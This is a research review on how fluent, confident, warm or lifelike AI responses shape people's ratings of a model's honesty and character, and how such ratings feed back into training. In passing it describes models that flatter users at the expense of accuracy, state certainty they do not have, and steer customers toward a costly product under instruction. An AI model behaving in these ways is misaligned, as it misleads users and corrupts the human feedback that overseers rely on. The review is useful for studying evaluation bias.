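# How Coherence, Emotional Tone and Perceived Aliveness Affect People's Judgements of an AI's Character

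## What evaluators see and what they infer

In human evaluation of a language model, people read the model's responses and rate them or choose between them. They may judge whether an answer is correct or useful, and also whether the model itself is honest, kind, fair or trustworthy. Judging the model is harder, because its character shows in what it does across many situations that the rater never sees. The rater usually sees only text, and often a single response. Developers train models on people's ratings, so whatever sways raters can shape later models.

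Suppose a user asks an AI whether to tell a friend that her plan for a café will probably fail. In a plain answer, the AI advises the user to speak before the friend signs the lease, show her two costs she left out, and admit that the demand forecast may be wrong. In a warm answer, it gives the same advice but opens with "That sounds like a hard position to be in" and closes by wishing them both well. In a third answer, it gives the same advice and adds that it felt uneasy reading the question and cares how things turn out.

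All these answers recommend candour and admit a doubt, which is some evidence of honesty, though one piece of advice is weak grounds for judging the model's character. The warm answer also shows something about style, but its warmth may go along with considerate conduct or may come from one line in the developer's instructions, and the text doesn't show which. The remark about unease is an assertion, and if it is false, that answer is less honest than the plain one, even if some readers find it more sincere. An experimenter who adds remarks about feelings therefore varies the model's claims as well as its tone, so the answers' content is not strictly identical.

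### Manner, character and trust

Surface coherence is how well ordered, fluent and logically connected a text appears, whether or not its reasoning is sound. Behavioural consistency is how reliably a model acts on the same values across situations. Suppose the friend herself asks the model about her café and the model praises the plan. Each reply could be coherent, and no single reply can reveal that the model has told each person what she wanted to hear. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

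Emotional expressiveness is the feeling a response displays through warmth, enthusiasm, sympathy, emojis or statements about the system's own emotions. Perceived aliveness is the reader's impression that the system is animate or has a mind, whether or not that is true. Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, distinguish animacy, the sense that something is alive and acts of its own volition, from anthropomorphism, which is attributing human characteristics to it. A text can be expressive without seeming alive, as a warm greeting card is, and a curt refusal may still strike a reader as the work of something with a will.

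A model's character is its stable dispositions to behave honestly, kindly, fairly and so on across many situations. This is different from the capacity for moral judgement. Liew and colleagues define "perceived morality" as how far people regard an entity as able to tell right from wrong. A swindler can do that too, so a high score on such a scale doesn't show that people think the model is good.

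*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives the usual account of trustworthiness, dividing it into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a specific domain. Benevolence is the wish to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any selfish motive. Integrity is adherence to principles which that person finds acceptable. These parts can vary separately, so a well-meaning mentor who lacks ability may damage someone's career. Consistency alone doesn't amount to integrity, since a person can be consistently self-serving.

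Mayer and colleagues wrote their account of trust for people at work. They say people judge a party's integrity by the consistency of its past actions, credible reports from others, a belief that it has a strong sense of justice, and the match between its words and deeds. Someone rating a single response from a language model has almost none of this information. Mayer and colleagues also limit trust to an identifiable party that the truster sees as acting with volition. They argue that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. Whether a person trusts a model in this sense may therefore depend on how much it seems like an agent, and two raters who give the same score may mean different things by it.

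Mayer and colleagues also distinguish being willing to take a risk from taking it. Stated trust is what people report on a scale, and behavioural trust is what they do, such as following advice or sending money in an experimental game. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, measured both in 410 US adults. Participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw advice that they believed came from ChatGPT, and could then change their answer. Taking the advice correlated at 0.58 with stated trust in ChatGPT on that task and at 0.41 with stated trust in it generally, so the measures overlap but are not interchangeable. People who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT reported more general trust (r = 0.25) but took its advice slightly less (r = −0.10), and a Bayesian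 analysis gave strong evidence against a positive link with advice-taking. Neither measure captures judgements of character, and taking advice on population figures depends mostly on how able people think ChatGPT is.

### The lens model

In the 1950s the psychologist Egon Brunswik used a lens as a model of judgement, and Kenneth Hammond later applied the idea to clinical judgement. The judge wants to know a quality she cannot observe, such as a job candidate's future performance. She sees cues, which are features that may or may not go along with the quality, and combines them into a judgement. One side of the lens is the relation between the cues and the quality, and a cue's validity is how well it predicts the quality. The other side is the relation between the cues and the judgement, and a cue's use is how strongly it influences the judge. The Brunswik Society (2025) stresses that understanding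 a judgement requires studying both relations.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, set out the standard mathematics. Researchers fit one linear regression that predicts the true quality from the cues and another that predicts the judge's ratings from the same cues. The accuracy of the judge, which the literature calls achievement, is the correlation between ratings and truth:

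r_a = G · R_e · R_s + C · √((1 − R_e²)(1 − R_s²))

R_e is how well the cues predict the truth, and R_s is how consistently the judge applies her own rule. G, the matching index, is the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions. It is high when the judge weights the cues roughly according to how well each predicts the truth. C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It is above zero if, for instance, the judge picks up something valid that the researchers did not measure.

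An invented example shows what happens when a judge relies on a weak cue. Readers rate the honesty of many models from one response each, and researchers have separately measured how honestly each model behaves. Each response gives readers two independent cues, its warmth and whether it volunteers facts the user will not like.

| | Warmth | Volunteering unwelcome facts |
|---|---|---|
| Validity (correlation with honest behaviour) | 0.1 | 0.6 |
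| Use by reader A (correlation with A's ratings) | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Use by reader B (correlation with B's ratings) | 0.2 | 0.7 |

When C is zero and the cues are uncorrelated, achievement is the sum of each cue's validity times its use. Reader A scores 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.19, and reader B scores 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.44. Both readers apply their rules equally consistently (R_s = 0.73) and face the same environment (R_e = 0.61), so their scores differ only because of matching, which is 0.43 for A and 0.99 for B.

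Validity also depends on the environment in which it was measured. If a developer notices that readers such as A reward warmth and adds a warm opening to every response, the ratings A gives go up, honest behaviour doesn't change, and the old correlation of 0.1 may vanish. Warmth is easy to add. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) set a chatbot's warmth at one of three levels just by changing its prompt.

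Karelaia and Hogarth examined how well people judge in general by pooling 259 task environments from 78 papers. They found a mean achievement of 0.55, with matching at 0.81, consistency at 0.80 and predictability at 0.79. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 environments from 86 papers and also reports fairly high achievement on average.

Character ratings may be less accurate than the judgements Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed. They excluded studies with no measure of the truth, and a study that collects only ratings of a model's character has no such measure. Matching fell from 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues to 0.71 in tasks with more, and a page of prose offers far more than three. When judges had to find the cues themselves, as readers of an AI response do, C was 0.13, against 0.03 when researchers supplied them, which suggests that the judges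 used information the researchers had not modelled. The most effective feedback in the learning studies was information about how cues relate to outcomes, and people who rate a model's character rarely get any.

Lie detection is closer to this task, and people do it barely better than chance. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) used the lens model to test whether this is because people rely on the wrong cues or because liars give off few valid ones. Of the 158 behavioural cues that researchers have examined, most are unrelated to lying and most of the rest are only weakly related. This supports the second explanation, because even a judge who weighted the cues ideally would do poorly. The paper also reports that, across 153 samples of deception judgements, people strongly associated lying with an impression of incompetence (r = 0.59). If readers of AI text do the same, an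 incoherent answer could make a model seem less honest as well as less competent.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, applied the lens model to AI responses. They used a public dataset in which 1,396 people first said how much seven attributes, including factuality and helpfulness, mattered to them, and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey had not asked about, tracked the ratings at least as closely as text measures designed to represent the surveyed attributes. The study is evidence only about cue use, because participants gave overall scores, not judgements of character. A text measure of factuality is also a crude stand-in for what readers perceive.

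### Why an impression of manner might spread

The halo effect occurs when a favourable overall impression, or one liked trait, raises ratings of unrelated traits. Thorndike (1920) gave the effect its name after studying how army officers rated their subordinates on physical qualities, intelligence, leadership and character. The officers had emphatic instructions to judge each quality independently. The ratings correlated anyway, and Thorndike concluded that a general feeling about the man had influenced them all.

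Nisbett and Wilson (1977) pointed out in *The Halo Effect* that correlations cannot establish that a general impression of a person changes judgements of their specific traits, since good qualities may really go together. They therefore ran an experiment in which they filmed two interviews with the same Belgian college instructor, one warm and one cold, and showed one or the other to each of 118 students. Mean liking on an eight-point scale was 5.48 for the warm version and 3.18 for the cold. Most students who saw the warm version found his physical appearance appealing, and most who saw the cold version found it irritating. Ratings of his accent and mannerisms differed in a similar way. Another 34 students watched the tapes without sound and rated his looks and mannerisms almost the same in both, so his appearance had not changed.

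Most of the students whom the experimenters asked denied that liking the instructor had affected their ratings. Students who saw the cold version believed that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less, when in fact liking him less had lowered their ratings of those traits. Asking raters to set tone aside, or asking them afterwards whether it mattered, is therefore a weak safeguard.

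The experiment is less direct evidence about ratings of an AI's character than its fame suggests. The two interviews differed in the instructor's attitudes to students, and so in effect in his character as a teacher, and this difference affected how students rated his looks. In the cold interview, for example, he said that he allowed little discussion and could not trust students to do the reading. The concern about language models is the reverse, that manner affects judgements of character. Testing this requires responses with the same content and conduct that differ only in a chosen feature of manner. An experiment in *When You're Hot, You're Hot!* is closer to this test. Students who had heard that a lecturer was warm judged him a more effective teacher, less ruthless and more humane, than did students who had heard that he was cold.

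Nisbett and Wilson distinguished a weak and a strong form of the halo effect. In the weak form, people fill in what they don't know by assuming that a nice person has nice attributes. In the strong form, their overall impression changes how they perceive something they can see directly, such as the instructor's face. Rating a model's honesty from one response will mostly involve the weak form, because the reader has almost no information about honesty and guesses from what she has. Such a guess can be reasonable.

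Processing fluency is the ease with which a reader takes in a message. Chen and colleagues, citing work by Alter and Oppenheimer, describe how properties such as legibility shape impressions of a message's quality independently of its substance. The reader attributes the ease of reading to the merit of the content. Unlike the halo effect, this does not require the reader to like the writer. Fluency would probably affect judgements of competence or accuracy first, and judgements of honesty only indirectly. Liew and colleagues suggest that, in moral advice, polish and moral vocabulary may do more than the quality of the reasoning to make models seem morally credible. They offer this as an explanation of earlier findings. Their own survey could not test it, because it asked 758 people only to imagine consulting a model.

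Social psychologists have long found that people judge others largely on two dimensions. Susan Fiske and colleagues describe these as warmth, which covers friendliness and good intent, and competence, which covers capability. Kadambi and colleagues varied both in a chatbot, counting coherence as part of competence. Among the 58 people in that arm of the experiment, going from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, while the same step in warmth raised it by 0.6. Warmth also raised ratings of how human the chatbot seemed by 1.3 points, but competence had no significant effect on them. A single trust score can therefore reflect mostly perceived ability, which makes it a poor substitute for asking about kindness or honesty.

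Fiske's "warmth" also combines friendliness and moral character, which a study of character needs to separate because a person can have either without the other. Goodwin, Piazza and Rozin argued in 2014 that moral character and warmth are separable, and found that in most contexts information about character affected overall impressions of a person more than information about warmth did. If people care most about moral character but can observe almost none of it in an AI's response, whatever they take as a sign of it will strongly affect their ratings.

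Perceived aliveness has more than one dimension. In 2007 Gray, Gray and Wegner asked people to compare pairs of characters, including a baby, a dog, a robot and God, on capacities such as feeling pain and exercising self-control. The answers fell along two dimensions: agency, the capacity to think and plan, and experience, the capacity to feel. Colombatto and colleagues found much the same structure in views of ChatGPT. On average, people rated it 59 out of 100 for capacities like planning and reasoning, which the researchers call "intelligence", and 12 for capacities like happiness and fear. People who rated its intelligence higher took its advice more often, and people who rated its experience higher took it slightly less often. A remark about unease in the café answer is a cue to experience. It might affect how kind the model seems, but there is no strong reason to expect it to help the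 model's reputation for integrity, because keeping to principles is a matter of agency.

### Distortion or evidence

All of this can be interpreted in two ways. Manner may distort judgements of character, because readers respond to order, warmth or signs of life, which have little to do with how the model behaves. The ratings would then be wrong to the extent that manner influenced them. Alternatively, manner may be legitimate evidence of character and even part of it.

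The halo literature gives some support to the second reading. *Nature and consequences of halo error*, a 1993 critical review, challenges the long-standing view that correlated ratings are rater error. Ratings may correlate because the qualities themselves do. The review called for a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research because researchers could not reliably separate true halo from illusory halo.

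A difference in ratings between matched versions doesn't by itself show an error either. Suppose half of all models behave kindly when tested, and 70% of the kind ones write warmly, as do 50% of the others. A warm answer should then raise a reader's estimate that the model is kind from 50% to about 58%. A reader who moves that far has reasoned correctly, even though she rates the warm café answer above the plain one, while a reader who moves to 85% has overreacted. Researchers can use matched versions to measure how strongly manner affects ratings, but to tell these two readers apart, they also need separate data on how well manner predicts behaviour.

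No correlation will settle the separate claim that manner is part of character, because it depends on what a trait means. The claim is most plausible for kindness. An adviser who is needlessly harsh when telling a grieving person the truth has treated that person less kindly, whatever her intentions. It has some force for honesty too, where it can count against a polished answer, because a tone more certain than the evidence supports can mislead even when every sentence is true. It looks weak for fairness, which depends mainly on treating like cases alike. Even for kindness, the claim is limited. A gentle reply to a grieving user may be a kind act in itself, but a disposition to be kind also covers what the model does when gentleness conflicts with the user's interests.

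## Experiments that vary how coherent and confident an answer sounds

Participants in experiments on polished or confident text usually judge whether an answer is correct or good, and rarely whether its author seems honest, fair or kind. Experiments on factual answers are still relevant to judgements of character, because researchers can check the facts and so measure how far the wording misled readers. They can't measure this in the same way for moral advice, because nobody has an equivalent answer key.

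### Confident wording and missed errors

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether an assertive tone hides mistakes. They asked five language models for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and began each request with an instruction that raters never saw. One instruction told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another told it to sound cautious, defensive and uncertain. A third asked for simple words, and a fourth for technical language. One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of the 1,500 responses, and a separate group marked specific errors. Another group rated how assertive and complex the responses were, which confirmed that the instructions had worked. The researchers also checked 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rates.

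| Instruction to the model | Responses the crowd marked as factually wrong | Responses the researchers marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers found factual errors more than half as often as the researchers did in cautious responses, but less than a tenth as often in assertive ones. The instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so many probably skipped the check, especially when a response sounded confident. The complexity of a response did not significantly affect how often they reported factual errors.

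The instructions changed what the models wrote as well as how they wrote it, so the responses were not matched versions. When asked for a sloe gin recipe, one model given the cautious instruction said it knew little about sloe gin and explained ordinary gin instead. Cautious responses also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. The models refused 24% of requests under the cautious instruction, compared with 3.5% normally, and the table excludes refusals. The percentages in the researchers' column represent only 6 to 15 faulty responses per row, so the differences within that column may be due to chance. The gap between the columns is too large to be due to chance, although the researchers knew what they were testing and did not claim to be unbiased judges.

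An earlier part of the study gives more direct evidence of a halo effect. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed people a response that a model had written for a different request. The mismatch made the response irrelevant but no less factual, and people were told to judge factuality regardless of the request. They still marked these responses as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often than responses that matched the request. The researchers suspect that people form a quick opinion of a response and then expect to find errors that fit it.

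Refusing a reasonable request lowered a response's overall quality score the most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Quality correlated at 0.68 with assertiveness and at 0.53 with complexity. The correlation with assertiveness doesn't show whether raters liked confident answers or whether good answers struck them as confident.

### Polished falsehoods and clumsy truths

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) planted the errors themselves, so they knew where the errors were. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in several ways: correctly, with minor or major factual errors, or with the spelling or grammar mistakes of an English learner. Each type of answer had a version of about 100 words and one of about 50, and the researchers edited by hand any answers that didn't follow the instructions. For a question about coping with stress, the answer with major errors recommended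 ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga.

A crowd of 377 people compared the answers in pairs, as did GPT-4 and Claude-1, an early Anthropic model. Twenty "experts", who held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200 pairs. The results are Elo ratings, a system from chess. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64%, with a tie counting as half a win.

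| Answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Factually correct, bad grammar, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

The crowd ranked long answers with major factual errors above short correct ones, which is a finding about length. The last two rows test fluency better because those answers are equally long. The crowd was almost indifferent between the well-written false answer and the badly written correct one, while the experts strongly favoured the correct one, with an expected score of about 78%. Both language models ranked the false answer higher, with expected scores of about 63% for GPT-4 and 61% for Claude-1. This matters because developers also use models as judges.

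The crowd's results seem to reflect inattention more than a preference for style. Bad grammar lowered the crowd's rating of a correct answer by only 76 points, and major factual errors lowered it by 66. Crowdworkers and experts agreed barely more often than they would by chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement). Even when asked about accuracy alone, the crowd rated short answers with major errors almost the same as short correct ones.

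Both experiments used models that are now outdated. Wu and Aji first tested answers that GPT-4 wrote in 2023, and their main conclusion was the same when they published the paper at a conference in 2025. Hosking and colleagues measured the error rates of models such as Llama 2. Better models could make fewer errors, which would make trust in fluent text more reasonable, or their remaining errors could be harder to notice.

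### Longer explanations and stated certainty

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) separately varied how long answers were and how certain they sounded. Their 301 American participants each saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. The researchers also had each model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer.

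With the models' ordinary explanations, participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. Participants scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78. The explanations therefore left out information about the answers' reliability that was present in the models' internal confidence.

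Other participants saw answers that opened by saying the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. People were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in those with none. But long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical analysis favoured no difference. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that readers processed the explanations shallowly and used length as a cue. However, longer explanations also contain more reasons, so some readers may have been responding to an argument they lacked the knowledge to assess.

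Stated certainty also had a strong effect, but it can help readers. The researchers simulated a model that states its confidence accurately by keeping only the ratings of answers whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. In that subset, readers' estimates were closer to the truth and separated right answers from wrong ones better than with ordinary explanations. A confident tone misleads readers when it is unrelated to the model's internal confidence. In lens model terms, readers already used certainty as a cue, and the matching made that cue valid.

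### From correct answers to good character

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, measured judgements of character more directly. They asked 68 undergraduates to explain why ten acts, such as robbing someone at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, were or were not wrong, then paired the best explanation of each act with GPT-4's first attempt. The 286 US adults in the final analysis compared each pair on ten qualities, including which passage they agreed with more and which author was more virtuous or a better person. They could also state no preference, and they did not know that a machine had written one of the passages.

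GPT-4's lead on a quality could range from minus ten, if a participant favoured the students in all ten pairs, to ten, if the participant favoured GPT-4 in all ten.

| Quality | GPT-4's average lead |
|---|---|
| Intelligent | 2.96 |
| Rational | 2.40 |
| Trustworthy | 1.54 |
| Virtuous | 1.17 |
| Fair | 1.12 |
| A better person | 1.08 |
| Compassionate | −0.01 |

All but the last of these leads were statistically reliable. All the leads were modest. For example, someone would give GPT-4 a lead of one by picking it as the more virtuous author in four pairs and the student in three, with no preference in the rest. Only seven participants guessed that a machine had written any of the passages, so attitudes to AI are very unlikely to explain the result. People who favoured GPT-4 on one quality tended to favour it on others. A halo effect would produce this pattern, but so would passages that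 really were better in several respects.

The researchers took some steps to limit the influence of wording. They corrected the grammar of both sets of answers, removed phrases such as "In my opinion", and capped the length of GPT-4's answers, which were still about 25% longer on average (405 characters against 324). Vocabulary also differed: on the robbery, the student wrote that the man "hurt an innocent man", while GPT-4 referred to the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy". Both passages condemn the robbery, and neither contains information about how its author behaves. When participants later learned that one passage in each pair came from a chatbot, 70% said that word choice distinguished the two, and the same share said that length did. These explanations were given after the fact and concern how to identify the chatbot's passage, not why its author had seemed virtuous.

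A peer-reviewed reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to wording. The original design is consistent with that explanation but cannot confirm it, because GPT-4's answers differed from the students' in their reasons as well as their vocabulary. Aharoni and colleagues themselves call for closer matching of features such as length, and they note that style and content may be hard to separate when readers use word choice to work out what a passage means. A cleaner experiment would present the same reasons in two styles.

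Undergraduates are also easy to outperform. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT models with ordinary participants and then with an expert. In the first study, people rated a GPT model's explanations as slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than the participants' explanations. The second study compared GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the New York Times column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, but not significantly more nuanced.

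Weak student writing can't explain a result in which a chatbot was compared with a professional philosopher, but differences between the columnist's prose and the chatbot's still might. Participants also rated the advice rather than the adviser, and people can find advice trustworthy without thinking that whoever gave it would keep a promise. Moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, so ratings of correctness can't be checked. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in Scientific American, urged caution about such studies because the questions put to "The Ethicist" are so difficult.

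Two other comparisons with the same columnist used GPT-4 and asked how useful the advice was, which is yet another quality. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023) included online participants and business students among its raters. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, the researchers gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing so that style would be less likely to explain the ratings. Imitating his style narrows the difference in wording, but the advice itself can still differ.

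### Fluent language, valid argument and consistent conduct

Readers may admire a piece of moral reasoning because it is fluently written, because its argument is valid, or because they believe the author consistently acts on its principles. The studies above differ in which of these they varied and in what they asked people to judge.

| Study | What differed between responses | What people judged |
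|---|---|---|
| Hosking and colleagues | Assertive or complex wording, and with it some content | Factual and other errors; overall quality |
| Wu and Aji | Factual errors, language errors and length | Which answer was better |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Stated certainty and length of explanation | Probability that the answer was correct |
| Aharoni and colleagues | Author, and with it wording, length and reasons | Moral and intellectual qualities of the author and passage |
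| Dillion and colleagues | Author, and with it wording and advice | Moral correctness, trustworthiness and other qualities of the advice |

An argument can easily be fluent without being valid. "Lying is wrong because dishonesty is never right" reads smoothly but gives no reason, because the second half only restates the first. A clumsy sentence from someone still learning English, meanwhile, may contain a sound argument. None of the studies in the table presented a valid and an invalid moral argument that were equally well written and compared how people rated each author.

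*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) compares advice given with and without an argument. Among people who followed ChatGPT's advice, those who had seen an argument rated the advice as more plausible (4.31 against 3.49 on a scale from 0 to 6) and gave ChatGPT more moral authority (2.79 against 2.29). But the advice swayed people's judgements whether or not it came with an argument, so an argument may improve people's impression of an adviser without being what changes their minds. These ratings come only from people who followed the advice, and those who follow advice without an argument may differ from those who follow advice with one.

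Participants also judged the same advice differently depending on whether they believed it came from ChatGPT or a moral adviser. When the advice included an argument, those who believed it came from the adviser gave its source more authority than those who believed it came from ChatGPT (3.19 against 2.79), but found the advice less plausible (3.79 against 4.31). The text was identical, so neither difference can reflect the quality of the argument.

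*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) studied conversations rather than single passages. People discussed a donation with a language model or a human adviser, and they judged the models more rational, trustworthy and convincing. The models also shared more facts and justified their recommendations more often, so their higher ratings may partly reflect the substance of their advice. But the models were also more sycophantic, and people rated more sycophantic advisers, human or machine, as less manipulative, although flattery can itself be a form of manipulation. Everyone who talked to a model knew it was one, and this could have affected their ratings, unlike the blind ratings that Aharoni and colleagues collected.

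Final donations did not differ between people who had advice from a model, advice from a human or no advice. This seems to conflict with the finding that ChatGPT's advice influences moral judgements, but that study recorded people's opinions about a moral question, while this one recorded what they did with money. The trust people state and the trust they show in their behaviour may differ here, as they did in the experiment on population figures.

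As the café example showed, readers cannot tell from a single passage whether an AI behaves consistently. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023) holds that a reliable moral adviser must give the same advice on the same issue. It reports that ChatGPT did not, but influenced people anyway. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites other research on models whose concrete judgements depart from the principles they state, and on models that adapt their justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking.

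### Why a sign of competence is not a sign of integrity

Readers who can't check every fact have a reasonable basis for favouring coherent answers, because an orderly explanation usually takes some grasp of the subject. The experiments give this reasoning a little support. Hosking and colleagues counted factual errors themselves and found fewer in complex responses than in simple ones, though the numbers were small. Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues did slightly better than chance with ordinary explanations, so those explanations carried some information.

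The defence is weaker for language models than for people, because nearly all models write fluently, so fluency cannot separate good responses from bad. Hosking and colleagues recorded grammar or spelling errors in less than 1% of responses, while their own check found factual errors in about a fifth of ordinary ones. Incoherence is more informative, because an answer that contradicts itself must be wrong somewhere. Readers therefore have better reason to mark down an incoherent answer than to mark up a coherent one, which can still be wrong throughout.

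Even if coherence were a perfect sign of competence, it would reveal little about integrity. Suppose a developer instructs a model to steer customers towards an expensive insurance policy. A more capable model will write a better organised case for that policy, with fewer slips for a customer to notice, but it won't have any more integrity. A weaker model that tries to describe all the policies fairly may produce a muddle. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the customer has learned about the model's ability but not its integrity, which is whether it keeps to principles she would accept.

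People may still infer moral character from apparent ability. Hartwig and Bond found that an impression of incompetence correlates strongly with a judgement that someone is lying. In the experiment by Aharoni and colleagues, GPT-4's lead was largest on intelligence, less than half as large on virtue, and absent on compassion. We would expect roughly this pattern if an impression of ability partly carried over to judgements of moral qualities. But we would also expect it if GPT-4 gave better reasons and readers took good moral reasoning as modest evidence of a good person, so the pattern is at most suggestive evidence of a carry-over from ability.

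Confidence is more closely tied to honesty than fluency is, because saying "I am sure" makes a claim about one's own knowledge. A model misleads people when it says this about answers it has internally marked as doubtful. Anyone with access to the internal confidence scores can check for this over many answers, which would provide evidence about the model's conduct. Raters who see one answer at a time may instead reward unwarranted confidence. Hosking and colleagues found that responses written under the cautious instruction received the lowest quality scores. They also found that Llama 2, which its developer had trained heavily on human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of rated quality. They call this preliminary evidence that such training raises assertiveness faster than quality, since the models also differed in other ways. Another model, Cohere's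 Command 52B, received comparable quality scores while sounding less assertive.

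## Experiments that vary warmth and emotional tone

A confident tone mainly affects whether people believe an answer. A warm tone could affect judgements of character more directly, because friendliness suggests good intentions, which are part of what people mean by kindness. Researchers have told people that an AI means well, prompted chatbots to sound caring or gloomy, and changed the label on a sympathetic message. They usually measured trust, closeness or how human the AI seemed. Few asked about integrity, and none of the experiments below compared people's ratings with how the model behaved elsewhere.

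### Telling people what an AI wants

Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, ran a trust game with 400 US residents. Each participant picked one of eight players, identified only by letters, and then read a short description of that player. It described the player as a human or an AI agent, and as either a "partner" who "wants what's best for you" or an "opponent" who "wants what's best for them". It also rated the player's skill at the game as 1 or 10 out of 10. Participants then chose how many of their 10 tokens, each worth a penny, to send. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the other player could return any part of it or nothing. Participants gained from sending tokens only if the other player returned more than a third of the tripled amount.

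| Player | Tokens sent if the player "wants what's best for you" | Tokens sent if the player "wants what's best for them" |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 6.31 | 4.85 |
| AI agent | 6.32 | 3.47 |

People trusted a well-meaning AI as much as a well-meaning human, but they trusted a self-interested AI less than a self-interested human. Averaged over humans and AIs, the stated motive changed the amount sent by 2.15 tokens and the skill rating changed it by 0.67. Samson and Zaleskiewicz had predicted that competence would matter more for AI agents, but it didn't. The evidence that motive matters more for AIs than for humans is fairly weak (p = 0.04), and the effect is small (partial eta squared = 0.01). Motive itself had a much clearer effect (partial eta squared = 0.10).

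"Warmth" here refers to a statement about the other player's motives, which comes close to Mayer and colleagues' definition of benevolence. Participants never read a word from the player, so the experiment didn't test tone. Sending less money to a player described as having selfish motives is a sensible response to the description, so the result is no evidence that manner misleads people. The experiment also can't separate friendliness from moral character. Participants' ratings of how friendly and how trustworthy the player seemed correlated at 0.79, and the researchers averaged them into one warmth score.

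Samson and Zaleskiewicz hypothesize that people fear AI with goals of its own, and they plan to test this. They recommend that designers increase the perceived match between an AI's interests and the user's, but this would increase trust even if the interests didn't match. They also describe an experiment in which people played the game Coins with artificial agents trained to act selfishly or prosocially. People saw the prosocial agents as warmer and preferred to play with them. They were judging the agents' conduct, which is better evidence of character than a description or a tone of voice.

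### Chatbots prompted to sound warm

Kadambi and colleagues found that participants' trust in a chatbot depended far more on its competence than on its warmth. A second arm of their experiment varied cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling). Fifty-seven people, most of them young adults, chatted with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 prompted to show a minimal, medium or maximal level of each kind of empathy, and rated each version after two exchanges.

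Going from minimal to maximal cognitive empathy raised trust by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale and perceived usefulness by 0.9. The same increase in affective empathy made the chatbot seem 0.5 points more human but had no detectable effect on trust or usefulness. In the café example, the remark about feeling uneasy is closest to affective empathy, so these results suggest the remark would make the model seem more human without making people trust it more.

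Nearly all the gains came between the minimal and medium levels. Maximal warmth did not produce significantly more trust than medium warmth, and the same was true of both kinds of empathy. A chatbot may therefore lose trust by sounding cold, but it gains little by being very warm instead of moderately warm.

The prompts gave instructions about content as well as tone, so the versions did not differ only in warmth. A chatbot told to work out what the user feels may give better advice, which would explain why people found it more useful. Each participant also saw all nine combinations in their arm of the experiment. Seeing a cold version soon after a warm one probably makes the difference more noticeable than it would be to someone who uses a single chatbot.

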